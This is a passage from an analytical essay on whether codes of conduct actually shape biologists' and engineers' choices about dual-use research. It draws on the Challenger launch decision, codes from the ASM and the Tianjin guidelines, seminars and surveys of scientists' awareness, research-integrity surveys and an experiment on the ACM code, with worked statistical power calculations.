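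This seems a good reply to the claim that codes cannot work, but it is not evidence that any particular code does. Half of the objection also still stands, because codes are for people within what Lichtenberg calls the "normal ethical range", and a scientist who has knowingly joined a weapons programme is outside it.

Lichtenberg also argues that a code can influence even people who already agree with it. People are more willing to act when doing so achieves more good and requires less sacrifice, and for some kinds of action both depend on how many others do the same. A firm that gives up a dubious kind of advertising on its own loses customers and barely improves the market, but if a code leads the whole profession to give it up, no firm loses its position and the market changes. A code makes the norm visible, which gives each member some reason to expect that the others will comply.

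The argument is only partly convincing in biology. If one laboratory leaves a dangerous method out of its paper and a rival publishes it, the first laboratory loses credit without preventing the method's release. A code that most laboratories followed would reduce the loss of credit but do much less to keep the method secret, because a single publication is enough to release it. Lichtenberg thinks that compliance above a certain threshold probably suffices in most cases, but here nearly every laboratory would have to comply. Cheating is also harder to detect than in advertising, which is public, because few outsiders know which experiments a laboratory decided against.

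### Cover for people who refuse or report

On the night of 27 January 1986, Robert Lund, vice-president for engineering at the rocket manufacturer Morton Thiokol, recommended against launching the space shuttle *Challenger*. The engineers at a meeting he chaired had unanimously opposed the launch because the rubber rings that sealed the booster rockets became less resilient in the cold. The Space Center wanted to launch but would not without the company's approval. Luegenbiehl and Davis (1992), in *Engineering Codes of Ethics*, recount that Lund repeated his objections, then changed his mind after his boss asked him to think like a manager rather than an engineer. The shuttle exploded the next morning, killing all seven astronauts.

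Luegenbiehl and Davis regard a code as primarily a contract between professionals who want to serve an ideal better together than they could separately. On this view, a code can help someone in Lund's position because a refusal to sign becomes the position of the profession rather than one man's stubbornness, and any replacement would have to refuse too. A professional society's code might give the same support to a biologist who refuses to work on a project.

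The case also shows how weak this support can be. Lund gave way even though every major American engineering society had had a code since 1915, about seventy years earlier. Luegenbiehl and Davis report that the societies generally do not enforce their codes. An engineer who breaks one is unlikely to be expelled or even formally censured, and will mostly suffer a guilty conscience and the bad opinion of those who know. Without enforcement, a code gives less support to an engineer who refuses to sign.

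Some codes in biology do promise help. Item 10 of the Australian Society for Microbiology's code, which Rappert reproduces in full, requires members to support colleagues who get into difficulties by following it, and to support the society's efforts to protect them. This provision is unusually practical, but its value depends on whether the society has lawyers, money or influence with the employer. Reporting a colleague is riskier than refusing to take part, because it also threatens someone else's career. The mathematician Michael Atiyah told UNESCO's commission on the ethics of science that scientists must have the right to denounce colleagues' practices without fear of reprisals, because biological weapons are so easy to hide. Usually only employers and the law can secure that right, though a professional society can endorse it.

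### Codes without sanctions

Canada made the case against codes without enforcement in another of its 2005 papers, *Thoughts on the functions of codes of conduct*, subtitled "potential weaknesses and solutions". The key weakness, as the previous section described, is that people can ignore a code without consequences. In the passage that Whitby and colleagues quote, Canada also warned that "false or unrealistic expectations can damn the best of ideas".

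Defenders can reply that a code need not contain its own penalty, because other bodies may attach one. The American Medical Association can do no more than expel a member, who may go on treating patients. But according to Lichtenberg, state licensing boards may treat the association's code as evidence of the proper standard when they decide whether to revoke a doctor's licence. Lawyers face more direct enforcement, because state supreme courts adopt a code as a binding rule and a lawyer who breaks it can be disbarred.

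Biologists do not generally need a licence to do research, so a code for them mostly cannot be enforced through licensing. The nearest substitutes are gatekeepers, such as the funders and employers in the suggestions Freeman collected, or journals that require authors to comply. Rappert notes that there is less doubt about whether enforceable codes work, though a code that only restates existing law may be redundant.

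A code enforced with penalties also has to set narrow duties that can be checked. A funder can fairly withdraw a grant from a scientist who failed to submit a risk assessment, but hardly from one who reflected too little on the welfare of humankind, because nobody could tell how much reflection was enough. Narrow duties will miss some of the judgement that codes are meant to encourage.

Informal sanctions are the remaining possibility. Lichtenberg thinks fear of disapproval from peers motivates most people, and this seems right. But the peers have to know both the code and what their colleague did, and in a large field very few may know both.

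### Teaching, and the value of writing a code

Several defenders of codes value the process of writing a code more than the finished text. Rappert quotes the slogan "a code is nothing, coding is everything". Scientists who have to decide what their code should cover must discuss which experiments worry them, where they disagree and who should decide. Early disagreement can therefore be useful, and there is no great hurry to finish. Canada similarly suggested in its paper on legislation that people who have had a code explained to them and agreed to it may feel more personally involved than people who only obey a federal law.

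Rappert also records the objection that other activities might do the same job more directly. For example, a university that wants its students to understand dual-use research could teach them about it. A code can still help by giving lecturers a reason to include the subject and a text to debate, but then the course is mainly responsible for what students learn.

If the benefit of a code comes from writing it, most of that benefit goes to the people who write it, perhaps a committee of twenty in a society with thousands of members. A template from an international body is quick to adopt because the societies that adopt it skip the arguments involved in writing one. Some participants at a 2006 London workshop organised by the Royal Society and two international science bodies had a similar concern. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Developments in Codes of Conduct Since 2005* (2008)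 records their view that "simply reaffirming codes of conduct" does not further clarify what the codes mean. They wanted scientists to help formulate them.

### The charge that codes fend off regulation

Some critics argue that codes do harm by persuading politicians that stronger measures are unnecessary. Rappert found some people who openly wanted this. In 2002 a representative of the American Society for Microbiology told Congress that a self-imposed code with oversight was "preferable to a mandated regime". The British parliamentary committee that wanted research councils to enforce a code warned scientists that politicians might place "ill-judged restrictions" on them if they did not regulate themselves.

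Industry representatives in Britain and the United States preferred some increase in formal regulation to voluntary codes, which they thought would probably be ineffective. Rappert suggests another possible motive, which is that drug and biotechnology companies are already heavily regulated and may prefer a precise rule to an open-ended ethical commitment.

Defenders of codes reply that legislation cannot govern the judgements that matter most, so there was often no better rule for a code to displace. They also say codes do things that regulation does poorly, such as clarifying who is responsible for what and prompting people to think about questions they have not yet formed a view on.

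The charge is hard to settle because the effect of the codes, unlike the motive, is undocumented. Several countries passed laws on the security of dangerous microbes after 2001, while codes were being discussed, so codes clearly did not prevent all regulation. Those laws mostly dealt with who may hold pathogens and how to lock them up. Nobody knows whether governments would have done more about the choice and publication of experiments if they had not been offered codes. The charge is strongest against a code that contains only general statements, since such a code provides little beyond reassurance.

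### One clause, two sides

Biodefence, the effort to protect people against biological weapons, is a good test of whether a text can guide anyone, because defenders sometimes need to study what an attacker would make. Canada's *Biodefence* (2005) describes the scientists involved as working on a "thin edge".

Members of the American Society for Microbiology were arguing about military research long before the society put the phrase "contrary to the welfare of humankind" into its 1985 code. In 1970, after President Nixon had ended the American weapons programme, a resolution at the society's annual meeting called for converting offensive facilities to peaceful uses. The society's president, R. Hungate, nevertheless supported continued research into biological warfare. According to Rappert, Hungate thought it could help prevent disease, lead to weapons that incapacitate rather than kill, and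 reduce fears about what was going on. Both he and his opponents could have signed the 1985 code in good conscience. The society easily applied the code in 2002, when it declared bioterrorism a violation, but almost everyone would have condemned bioterrorism without a code.

The Australian Society for Microbiology's code is more specific. Under item 12, members must not "engage knowingly in research for the production or promotion of biological warfare agents". Rappert tests this wording against the American projects that the *New York Times* revealed in September 2001. They included the copy of a Soviet germ bomb and a Defense Intelligence Agency plan to genetically modify the anthrax bacterium to make it more potent. The plan's stated purpose was to find out whether existing vaccines would work against a variant that Russian scientists had identified.

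An opponent of the plan could cite item 12 directly, because enhanced anthrax is a biological warfare agent and the scientists would knowingly produce some. A supporter could cite the same item but stress the word "for", arguing that the research was for testing a vaccine and the bacterium was only a means to that end. The supporter could also cite item 9, which requires members to keep up with new developments, and item 11, which requires them to help protect the community from microbiological hazards. Few people would defend a ban on all biodefence research, since it would forbid microbiologists to protect their own country's population. But if item 12 permits some of this research, it does not specify which.

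The treaty has the same problem, since its ban also depends on purpose, but a code can be more specific. In November 2002, nine non-governmental organisations agreed draft recommendations for a biodefence code. These ruled out building any delivery device designed for hostile use, even for defensive purposes, and rejected making novel agents for threat assessment, even those that differ by a single gene. The copied bomb would clearly have broken the first rule. The anthrax plan is less certain, because the second rule covers only agents that did not previously exist, and the Russians had already described a variant. A scientist could still use this draft to make a decision, but governments that run biodefence programmes would be very unlikely to accept it. It fits Lichtenberg's trilemma, since it is specific enough to be useful and therefore controversial.

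Another solution is to keep the general wording and appoint someone to interpret it. In the United States, the National Society of Professional Engineers has a board that answers members' questions about its code and publishes its opinions. Luegenbiehl and Davis report that about 200 of these had appeared in collected volumes covering the years up to 1975. Rappert favours a tiered arrangement in which national and possibly international bodies advise on difficult cases. The Arms Control Association's *Critical Guidance* calls for a more precise code to help biodefence scientists recognise offensive work, a mechanism for reporting it, and an independent international authority to counsel worried scientists. Such advice would help a virologist with a specific experiment in mind. But Rappert observes that a powerful country can dismiss other people's concerns about its own programme.

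### What the later texts ask of people

Four later texts have received the most international attention. Three are statements of principle that others can use to write codes: the InterAcademy statement on biosecurity of 2005, the Hague Ethical Guidelines of 2015, which concern chemistry, and the Tianjin guidelines of 2021. The fourth, the Dutch biosecurity code of 2007, is a national code. In the table, "review" means review of research projects.

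| Text | Type | Addressed to | Duty to report | Penalty | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterAcademy statement (2005) | Aspirational, with some advice | Individual scientists and local scientific communities | Yes: raise concerns about treaty violations with appropriate people or authorities | None | People who oversee or evaluate research should promote the principles |
| Dutch code (2007) | Advisory | Scientists, research institutions, funders, publishers, and those who store or ship materials | Yes: report suspected misuse, and protect people who do so | None of its own | Screen projects for dual-use aspects at the application stage and during the work |
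| Hague Ethical Guidelines (2015) | Aspirational, with some advice | People who work in chemistry, teachers and policymakers | Yes: report misuse to the relevant authorities | None | Supervisors should ensure that those under them do not misuse materials or facilities |
| Tianjin guidelines (2021) | Aspirational, with some advice | Scientists, institutions and governments | None stated | None | Institutions should set up oversight and monitor risks |

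None of the four texts includes a penalty, so Canada's objection applies to all of them unless a gatekeeper adopts and enforces the text. The newest, the *Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists* (2021), from Tianjin University and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, is the weakest on reporting. Its ten principles cover ethical standards, law, responsible conduct, research participants, management of the research process, training, publication, public engagement, institutions and international cooperation, but none calls for a scientist who suspects misuse to tell anyone. A university could add such a duty to its own code, but one that copied the principles unchanged would leave it out.

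The Tianjin text is stronger on what institutions should do. Under it, research, funding and regulatory bodies should set up ways of monitoring and reducing risks, and establish a training system. An outsider could check whether they have done so, and whether scientists receive ethical training regularly, which is another of the text's principles. "Regularly" leaves room for interpretation, though, and a lax university might apply it to one lecture every five years.

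Other principles are much harder to break. Scientists should "consider potential biosecurity concerns at all stages", but someone who considered them for a minute and carried on has arguably complied. On publication, scientists and journals should "strike a balance" between maximising benefits and minimising harm. An editor could cite that sentence to justify either printing a dangerous method in full or withholding it. This text has the same problem as item 12, and academies around the world have endorsed it. Its vagueness and its endorsements may be connected. Luegenbiehl and Davis remark that short codes are easier to get approved because their "necessary generality automatically obscures disagreement over details of conduct".

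The Dutch code comes closest to intervening in a decision. According to the BWC Implementation Support Unit, it deals with awareness-raising, research oversight, decisions about publication and communication, access, and the shipping of materials. Because it covers funders and publishers as well as scientists, a funder can raise the question of misuse when someone applies for money, even if the applicant has never heard of the code. Funders and publishers still have to choose to ask, and Dutch bird-flu research tested how well that worked a few years later.

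### How widely the texts have spread

The treaty's support unit compiled an inventory of existing codes in June 2008, three years after the meetings on codes. The most widely endorsed text in it is the InterAcademy statement, which 68 national science academies had backed. The International Union of Microbiological Societies had approved a code against the misuse of science in April 2006, and wanted all its member societies to adopt that code or develop their own. The union had 113 members and 14 associate members, representing over 100 countries, but the inventory does not record how many adopted the code or developed one.

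The other entries are modest. The Dutch academy published its code at the government's request. The Korean Society for Molecular and Cellular Biology issued a code of ethics in October 2005, as governments were finishing their year of discussion, but it did not specifically address biosecurity, misuse or biological weapons. The American national academies recommended that others write codes. UNESCO held consultations on science ethics in six cities, after which its executive board encouraged further consultation. Three years of activity had produced one widely endorsed statement and, in this inventory, two new codes specifically about misuse.

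Endorsement counts are a fairly indirect measure of what happens in laboratories. An academy's council can endorse a statement in an afternoon, while most of the country's biologists are not members of the academy and may never hear of it. The Tianjin guidelines have this kind of backing, which does not show how many universities have changed their rules. A more useful count would cover all institutions that do relevant research and record how many have a code covering misuse, how many teach it, and how many attach it to a grant or contract.

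### A calculation with invented figures

A code has to get through several steps before it changes anything, and the losses at each step compound. The figures below are invented to illustrate this.

If 1,000 scientists each face a choice that a code is relevant to, and 30 per cent of them know the code, that leaves 300. If 40 per cent of those see that it applies to their choice, 120 remain. If 10 per cent of those act differently because of it, the code changes 12 decisions out of 1,000.

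$$1{,}000 \times 0.30 \times 0.40 \times 0.10 = 12$$

Doubling any one of the percentages doubles the result to 24, so in that sense the steps matter equally, but some have more room for improvement than others.

| Change | Know the code | See that it applies | Act differently | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30% | 40% | 10% | 12 |
| Everyone knows the code | 100% | 40% | 10% | 40 |
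| Everyone who knows it sees when it applies | 30% | 100% | 10% | 30 |
| Half of those who see that it applies act on it | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60 |
| All three percentages double | 60% | 80% | 20% | 96 |

Publicity and compulsory teaching mainly raise the first percentage. Specific wording, worked examples and an advisory board should raise the second. Protection for people who refuse, a safe way to report and a penalty from a funder address the third. With these figures, perfect publicity and understanding would together change only 100 decisions, because nine out of ten people who knew exactly what the code required would still carry on as before. Canada's worry about sanctions is roughly the same.

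The multiplication is too simple in at least two ways. First, people who already know a code may care most about the subject. Suppose a compulsory course raises knowledge from 30 to 90 per cent, but the 600 newcomers are only half as likely as those who already knew the code to act once they see that it applies. The total then rises from 12 to 24, not to the 36 that the formula predicts. Second, Lichtenberg's argument about numbers implies that people will be readier to act when they know that their colleagues have read the same text, so spreading the code could raise the third percentage as well as the first.

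Twelve changed decisions might still be worthwhile, since a code costs little to introduce and one of the twelve might matter a great deal. Some could also be mistakes, such as when a nervous researcher abandons a useful and harmless vaccine project. An effect of this size would be very hard to detect. Suppose that 50 scientists in 1,000 would take the more careful course without a code, and 62 would with one. If researchers compared two groups of 1,000, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in four. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect by the usual statistical standard, they would need nearly 6,000 scientists in each group, all facing a relevant choice and willing to have their decisions recorded.

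## Surveys and seminars: what scientists know and say

The calculation above assumed that 30 per cent of scientists know the code that applies to them. The real figure in 2005 may well have been lower. In the months before governments met to discuss codes, two researchers visited biology departments across Britain. They found it very unusual for more than 10 per cent of an audience to have heard of the mousepox experiment, which specialists in biological weapons had been arguing about for four years.

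### The seminars in Britain

Brian Rappert and Malcolm Dando, who studies biological weapons at the University of Bradford, held 24 seminars in the United Kingdom and one in Germany between October 2004 and May 2005. *Codes of Conduct for the Life Sciences* (Dando and Rappert, 2005) explains that they decided against a questionnaire because earlier interviews had suggested that academics rarely thought about dual-use research. Many might have misunderstood written questions or felt threatened by them.

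The organisers used the departments' regular research seminars. Departments expect staff to attend these, so the audiences were not limited to people who already cared about weapons. Rappert, Chevrier and Dando report in *In-Depth Implementation of the BTWC* that the organisers contacted 85 departments, some of which had no seminar series, and that an average of 25 people attended each seminar. Departments could decline, so the least interested ones may be missing.

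Much of each session was about the mousepox experiment. The speakers asked whether the Australian team should have published the result in a scientific journal, talked to *New Scientist* as well, or done the experiment at all. They then raised a proposed national oversight committee and, if time allowed, codes of conduct. They questioned participants' reasoning but mostly kept their own opinions to themselves. They recorded the sessions, and each analysed the transcripts independently.

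Dando and Rappert found little evidence that participants regarded biological weapons or bioterrorism as a substantial threat, or thought that life-science research contributed to it. They also found little evidence that participants knew about the debates on dual-use research or were familiar with the BWC.

Someone can know the treaty well and still doubt that bioterrorism is a substantial threat, so not all of this should be treated as ignorance. Dando and Rappert inferred people's views of the threat from what they said, without asking directly, and in some sessions many participants said nothing. The figure for the mousepox experiment is firmer, because the speakers increasingly asked how many people had heard of it. In the 24 British seminars, Rappert and colleagues also counted 19 participants who brought up any information of their own about misuse policy, arms control or the history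 of biological weapons, and three of them got it wrong. Rappert and Dando put the total British audience at over 600, so about 3 per cent showed any independent knowledge, though some who stayed silent may have had it too.

The participants' arguments matter as much as their lack of knowledge. Their main argument against reviewing experiments in advance was that someone else would do the work anyway. One participant compared preventing it to "trying to stop the sun rising tomorrow morning". Participants also often said that a national review system would delay useful research and be easy to evade, and that British biology already had too many rules. Rappert and colleagues point out that believing research and its publication are inevitable leaves little role for a code. Teaching people who believe this what the BWC prohibits would not obviously change their view.

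At one of the last British seminars, by contrast, the audience was mostly first-year biology students, and the balance of opinion favoured limiting publication, giving up some lines of research and imposing oversight. One seminar is very little evidence, but it counts against the idea that scientists resist oversight because they are uninformed. The students presumably knew less than their lecturers about both biology and its regulation, and they had no grants or publication records to protect.

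### The seminars abroad

From autumn 2005 to mid-2006 the organisers took the seminar to four more countries, holding 12 sessions in the United States, seven in South Africa, four in the Netherlands and two in Finland. They expected to have to redesign it for each country, but the discussions were largely similar. In every country, participants worried that restrictions would get in the way of knowledge needed for medicine and defence.

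The American audiences knew considerably more about biosecurity, unsurprisingly, since nearly all the host organisations received biodefence money, but they responded in broadly the same way as the others. Knowing about the issue apparently did not make scientists much keener on controls, although comparing a few invited audiences cannot establish this.

In South Africa, opinion was sharply divided between institutions. Participants were overwhelmingly receptive to the proposed policies in two of the seven seminars and overwhelmingly critical in three. In the critical seminars, people questioned the visitors' motives and described bioterrorism as an American preoccupation. An international code could easily meet the same suspicion, however well its promoters publicised it.

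The Dutch seminars were the hardest to arrange. The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences endorsed them and wrote to the directors of research schools, and the organisers offered to pay their own travel costs, but they held only four seminars after hoping for at least eight. Rappert and colleagues suspect that the people they contacted saw little relevance in the subject. The academy may have had similar difficulty getting departments to read the Dutch biosecurity code, which it published in 2007.

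Two governments described similar problems. Australia's 2005 paper on its scientists' low awareness added that "strong advocacy is required to overcome natural resistance or ignorance". The passage, which Whitby and colleagues quote, gives no figures to support this judgement. In 2011 Japan reported a study of university teaching, carried out by its National Defense Medical College and the University of Bradford. The study found that courses made some reference to dual use but lacked biosecurity topics, mainly because of full curricula, a shortage of time, money and expertise, and doubt about whether students needed the subject.

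### The American survey

In 2007 the National Research Council, the working arm of the American national academies, surveyed life scientists with the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a general scientific society. The Council published the results in *A Survey of Attitudes and Actions on Dual Use Research* (2009). The AAAS had nearly 65,000 members in the life sciences and valid e-mail addresses for 24,194 of them. It wrote to 10,000, of whom 1,954 answered at least some questions and 1,570 finished, a response rate of about 16 per cent.

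Of the 1,744 people who answered the question, 260, or 15 per cent, said they had changed how they conducted or managed research because they feared someone might misuse it for bioterrorism. This was the main finding, and it surprised most of the committee responsible for the report. A few months later, 59 attendees at a biosecurity conference in Budapest guessed how many American life scientists had made such changes, and 43 said fewer than ten.

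A low response rate is a particular problem for a percentage like this one, because people who work with dangerous microbes, or worry about them, are more likely to open a questionnaire on bioterrorism. There is some sign that this happened. A quarter of respondents said they had worked with "select agents", the microbes and toxins that the American government regulates most strictly, but the committee estimated that fewer than 10 per cent of the country's life scientists could legally be doing so. Part of the gap has other explanations, since the question covered work done before registration became compulsory and some respondents may not have known which agents were on the list.

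Researchers can sometimes correct for such a bias by comparing those who answered with those who did not. They could not do so here because the association had separated names from answers to protect confidentiality, according to *Approach*, the National Research Council's chapter on method. The committee therefore warned against applying the results to American life scientists in general.

The true share among the 10,000 could be anywhere from 2.6 per cent, if nobody who skipped the question had changed anything, to 85 per cent, if everyone who skipped it had. The upper figure is absurd, but a true share of 5 or 10 per cent is quite possible. If the respondents were telling the truth, even the minimum of 260 people is far more than most of the Budapest audience expected.

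The National Academies' *Results of the Survey* shows that the changes were mostly small and early. The most common, reported by 156 people, was to talk less about their research. Seventy-two had decided against working with particular people, 69 had dropped a project or experiment, 38 had modified a manuscript and 24 had decided not to submit one, with some people reporting several changes. Among those who considered their own current research dual-use, 38 per cent had changed something, compared with 11 per cent of those who did not. This fits the idea that people act once they see that a risk applies to them, though taking precautions may also have led some to start calling their work dual-use.

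These are changes in practice by the respondents' own account, but the survey gives no reason to credit codes for them, because its question was about fear of misuse and did not mention codes. Some of the changes may not have been good. The 15 per cent would include, for example, a professor who turned away a student because of her nationality. A few respondents wrote hostile comments about foreign scientists, and the committee worried that some people were overreacting by breaking off collaborations and keeping foreigners out of their laboratories.

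Respondents liked the idea of codes. Their support for various measures was roughly as follows.

| Measure | Support |
|---|---|
| Lead researchers make the first assessment of their own work's dual-use potential | 87% |
| Professional societies have codes covering dual-use research | 82% |
| Students receive lectures and materials on dual-use research | 68% |
| Institutions give scientists mandatory training | 55% |
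| Scientists take an oath | 38% |
| The federal government increases its oversight | 26% |
| Someone restricts the publication of findings with dual-use potential | 21% |

Support was highest for measures that leave decisions to scientists and lowest for those that let others stop them. Some of the 82 per cent may have wanted a code because they expected it to change little, or because they preferred it to regulation. The survey does not distinguish these motives from a belief that codes work.

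Far fewer people knew whether they already had a code. Asked whether any society they belonged to had one that covered dual-use research, 66 per cent did not know and 16 per cent said yes. They most often named the American Society for Microbiology (101 mentions), whose code condemns biological weapons but does not mention dual-use research. The AAAS, to which everyone in the survey belonged, came second (85 mentions). It has no code of conduct for its members and formally decided against a broad one in the late 1980s. The National Academies add that no scientific society had a code specifically about dual-use research, so on a strict reading everyone who said yes was wrong.

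The American survey and the seminars are now almost two decades old, and Whitby and colleagues were still citing the seminars in 2020 when they argued for an international code. Both predate the 2021 Tianjin guidelines, so neither can show how many scientists know those guidelines.

### Norms and admitted misconduct

Surveys of research integrity come closer to relating norms to behaviour. They mostly concern fabrication (inventing data), falsification (manipulating data) and lesser faults called questionable research practices, such as leaving a study's flaws out of the paper. These are not biosecurity problems, but the scientists surveyed are similar and face real temptations.

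The Dutch National Survey on Research Integrity of 2020 invited academics in every field. *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors* (Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues, 2022) reports the results from 6,813 completed questionnaires. The response rate was 21.2 per cent at the eight institutions that supported the survey, the only ones for which it could be calculated reliably. The paper estimates that 4.3 per cent of respondents had fabricated data in the previous three years and 4.2 per cent had falsified data, each plus or minus about 1.4 percentage points. It also found that 51.3 per cent frequently engaged in at least one of 11 questionable practices.

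People do not readily confess to fraud, so the survey asked about it with a technique called randomised response. Here is a simple version with invented numbers. Each person privately rolls a die, answers "yes" on a one and "no" on a six whatever the truth is, and otherwise answers honestly. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is a confession, but the overall rate can still be calculated. If 20 per cent say "yes" and $p$ is the true share of offenders, then

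$$0.20 = \tfrac{1}{6} + \tfrac{4}{6}\,p, \qquad p = 0.05.$$

How a survey asks about misconduct may greatly affect the answers. *Questionable Research Practices and Misconduct Among Norwegian Researchers* (Kaiser, Drivdal and colleagues, 2021) reports a 2018 survey that received 7,291 responses to 31,206 questionnaires. Only 0.2 to 0.3 per cent reported fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. Dutch scientists may really commit more misconduct, but a difference of more than tenfold between two such similar countries is probably due partly to how the surveys asked.

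People also report much more misconduct by others than by themselves. *How do PhD candidates perceive good research practices in the Netherlands Code of Conduct for Research Integrity?* cites reviews in which 2 to 3 per cent of researchers admit to fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, while 14 to 30 per cent have seen it in colleagues. Some offenders surely lie, but the gap does not show that most do. If 2 per cent of scientists offend and each scientist knows the work of ten colleagues well, about 18 per cent will know at least one offender, so there would be a gap even if everybody answered honestly.

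The Dutch result most relevant to codes concerns subscription to scientific norms, meaning how strongly people endorse them. Respondents who scored one standard deviation higher on this scale had lower odds of misconduct (odds ratio 0.79). The odds ratio was 0.62 for those who thought reviewers were more likely to detect bad practice. If 8 per cent of a group had committed fraud, these ratios would correspond to about 6.4 and 5.1 per cent in otherwise similar groups.

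Fear of detection therefore has the stronger association, as we would expect if Canada's argument about sanctions is right. But the uncertainty ranges overlap heavily, and the range for norms, 0.63 to 1.00, only just includes no association. Causation could run the other way, since a scientist who has falsified a result may afterwards find reasons to think less of the norm. The survey would also exaggerate the link between weak norms and fraud if offenders who believed in the norms were too ashamed to take part.

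Endorsing a norm is also different from knowing a code. Respondents' endorsement of scientific norms averaged 6.1 out of 7, which leaves little room for a code to raise it. Every Dutch university has adopted the national integrity code, which is separate from the biosecurity code, so the survey had no comparison group without one. The survey does show that questionable practice can be common in a country where every university has adopted a code, but the practice might have been worse without it.

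It is hard to say how common questionable research practices are, because surveys count different things. In *Is something rotten in the state of Denmark?*, Schneider, Allum and colleagues (2024) surveyed 3,402 researchers in Denmark and 1,307 in four other countries. They complain that others often confuse the number of people who have used a questionable practice with how often it is used. They found that many researchers had used such practices, but not systematically. A code that halved how often researchers used them could leave the number who had ever done so almost unchanged, and a survey that counted only people would miss the effect.

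### Whether codes or education come first

Australia doubted that a code could raise awareness without education, while the Dutch hoped that their code would help to raise it. Dando and Rappert went further than Australia and called education an "essential prerequisite" to developing codes.

The American survey is the best evidence for Australia's side. If two-thirds of a society's more responsive members do not know whether they have a code, publishing another will not inform many people. Whitby and colleagues add the case of the Dutch bird-flu researchers. In 2011, when the Dutch code was four years old, one of the researchers said he had never imagined American advisers would object to the paper. His surprise is only weak evidence about the code, because a person can know it and still misjudge how a foreign committee will react.

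There are also arguments for the Dutch side. The Royal Society (2005) held that producing any code raises awareness among the people it is for. Rappert and colleagues observe that work on codes and interest in education had each encouraged the other, and the British seminars are an example, since Dando and Rappert timed their analysis for the diplomatic meetings on codes. Waiting for education also has a drawback, because lecturers who have never heard of the problem are unlikely to make room for it in their teaching. The Japanese study found that doubt about the need for biosecurity teaching was one reason for its absence.

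On balance Australia was right that a code has to be publicised, but Dando and Rappert's "prerequisite" seems too strong, because a society can write a code and a course together. It matters more whether anyone has to take the course or read the code. In December 2005 Germany favoured licences for people who work in genetic engineering or with disease-causing microbes. To get one, a scientist would need training in the BWC and in ethical decision-making. That would ensure that people in the riskiest fields had at least heard of the treaty, although the American seminars suggest that many would still object to controls.

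A fairly cheap study could settle the disagreement. Some departments would receive a code, some a course, some both and some neither, and a year later researchers would ask everyone the same factual questions about the treaty and dual-use research. Asking the questions in ordinary departmental meetings, as Rappert and Dando did, would avoid relying on the 16 per cent who answer e-mails.

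## Controlled experiments: does reading or signing a code change choices

Nobody appears to have run a randomised trial of whether reading or signing a code changes biologists' choices. In the nearest equivalent, researchers showed a professional code to some software developers but not others, then asked them all how they would handle several ethical problems. Psychologists and economists have run much larger experiments on similar interventions, such as moral reminders, signed declarations and oaths. Most of these gave people a chance to cheat for money, so the researchers could observe behaviour as well as stated intentions.

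### The ACM experiment

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the world's largest computing society, adopted a code of ethics in 1972 and revised it in 2018. The ACM says the code is "intended to serve as a basis for ethical decision making". *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether the code serves that purpose.

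McNamara and colleagues first needed realistic dilemmas, but in pilot interviews, software researchers struggled to remember ethical decisions they had made at work or were uncomfortable discussing them. The team drew instead on 82 posts about ethics from a website where programmers ask each other for advice, and on an older study of business students. They wrote 21 vignettes, tested them on nine graduate students and kept 11. Where they could, they chose vignettes on which the students had disagreed, because people do not need a code to make an obvious choice.

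The participants were 63 undergraduates on a software engineering course and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience. Everyone imagined joining a fictional company as its lead developer. The researchers told 90 participants, chosen at random, that the backbone of the company's culture was strong ethical standards. They told the other 78 that the backbone was the ACM code, showed them a short version and linked to the full text. For each vignette, participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

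One vignette resembles a lawsuit between two self-driving car companies, which began after an engineer took his employer's computer code home and then left for the competitor. In the vignette, a developer can either download company data to a personal hard drive and keep working at home, or stay late at the office. Among the professionals, 5 of the 49 who saw the code of conduct chose the hard drive (10.2 per cent), as did 6 of the 56 in the control group (10.7 per cent). Among the students, none of the 29 who saw the code of conduct chose the hard drive, and one of the other 34 did.

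Neither students nor professionals showed a statistically significant difference on any of the 11 vignettes. The largest gap was on another question about intellectual property, where 71 per cent of the professionals who saw the code chose the first option, compared with 50 per cent of the control group. In a single comparison, a gap that size would arise by chance only about one time in 40. But it is more likely to arise somewhere among 11 comparisons, and McNamara and colleagues corrected for this. Students showed almost no difference on the same question.

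The control group had also heard that the company valued ethics, so the experiment compared a code with a general appeal to behave well. It did not compare either with no message at all. The comparison is still useful for biologists, since most of them presumably already believe that their institution disapproves of weapons work.

Participants may also have ignored the code. The researchers tracked the students' use of the web pages, and all but two in the code group had either opened the full text or spent at least thirty seconds on the company description. Excluding those two did not change the results, though thirty seconds on a page is weak evidence that someone read the code. The researchers did not track the professionals, only 39 of whom had known that the ACM had a code.

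### What groups of fifty can detect

The professionals formed two groups of about 50, which is small for this purpose. Suppose that a share $p$ of people would choose an option without a code, and that each group has $n$ people. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5 per cent threshold, the gap between the groups has to be about

$$2.8\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}} = 2.8\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{50}} = 0.28$$

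when $p$ is one half. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the threshold, and 0.84, for the 80 per cent chance. A slightly more exact formula gives 27 percentage points. For the students, in groups of about 30, it gives roughly 33 points, and the correction for 11 comparisons raises both figures.

So the experiment would probably have detected a code that raised the share of professionals making a given choice from 50 per cent to nearly 80 per cent, but probably not one that raised it to 60 per cent. Detecting an effect of ten percentage points would take about 390 people in each group, and detecting one of five points would take nearly 1,600.

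Another problem with the hard-drive vignette is that few people chose the worse option. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from a fall of about 12 percentage points to a rise of about 11, so the result is compatible with a code that prevents nearly all copying or one that doubles it. Even if none of the 49 professionals who saw the code had copied the data, the difference would not have been significant after the correction.

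The title of NC State's press release, *Code of Ethics Doesn't Influence Decisions of Software Developers* (2018), is stronger than these numbers justify. In the release, Murphy-Hill says more carefully that the researchers "were unable to find any effect". The study is decent evidence that reading the ACM code does not greatly change decisions, but it provides little evidence about whether a code changes one decision in ten or twenty. Since a code requires few resources, even one in twenty might be worthwhile.

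### The students who remembered Volkswagen

Another vignette was about whether the developer would write software designed to evade a test. Volkswagen had done this with some of its diesel cars, which limited their pollution only when they detected an inspection. After the vignettes, participants could say whether any had reminded them of a news story, and 19 students mentioned Volkswagen.

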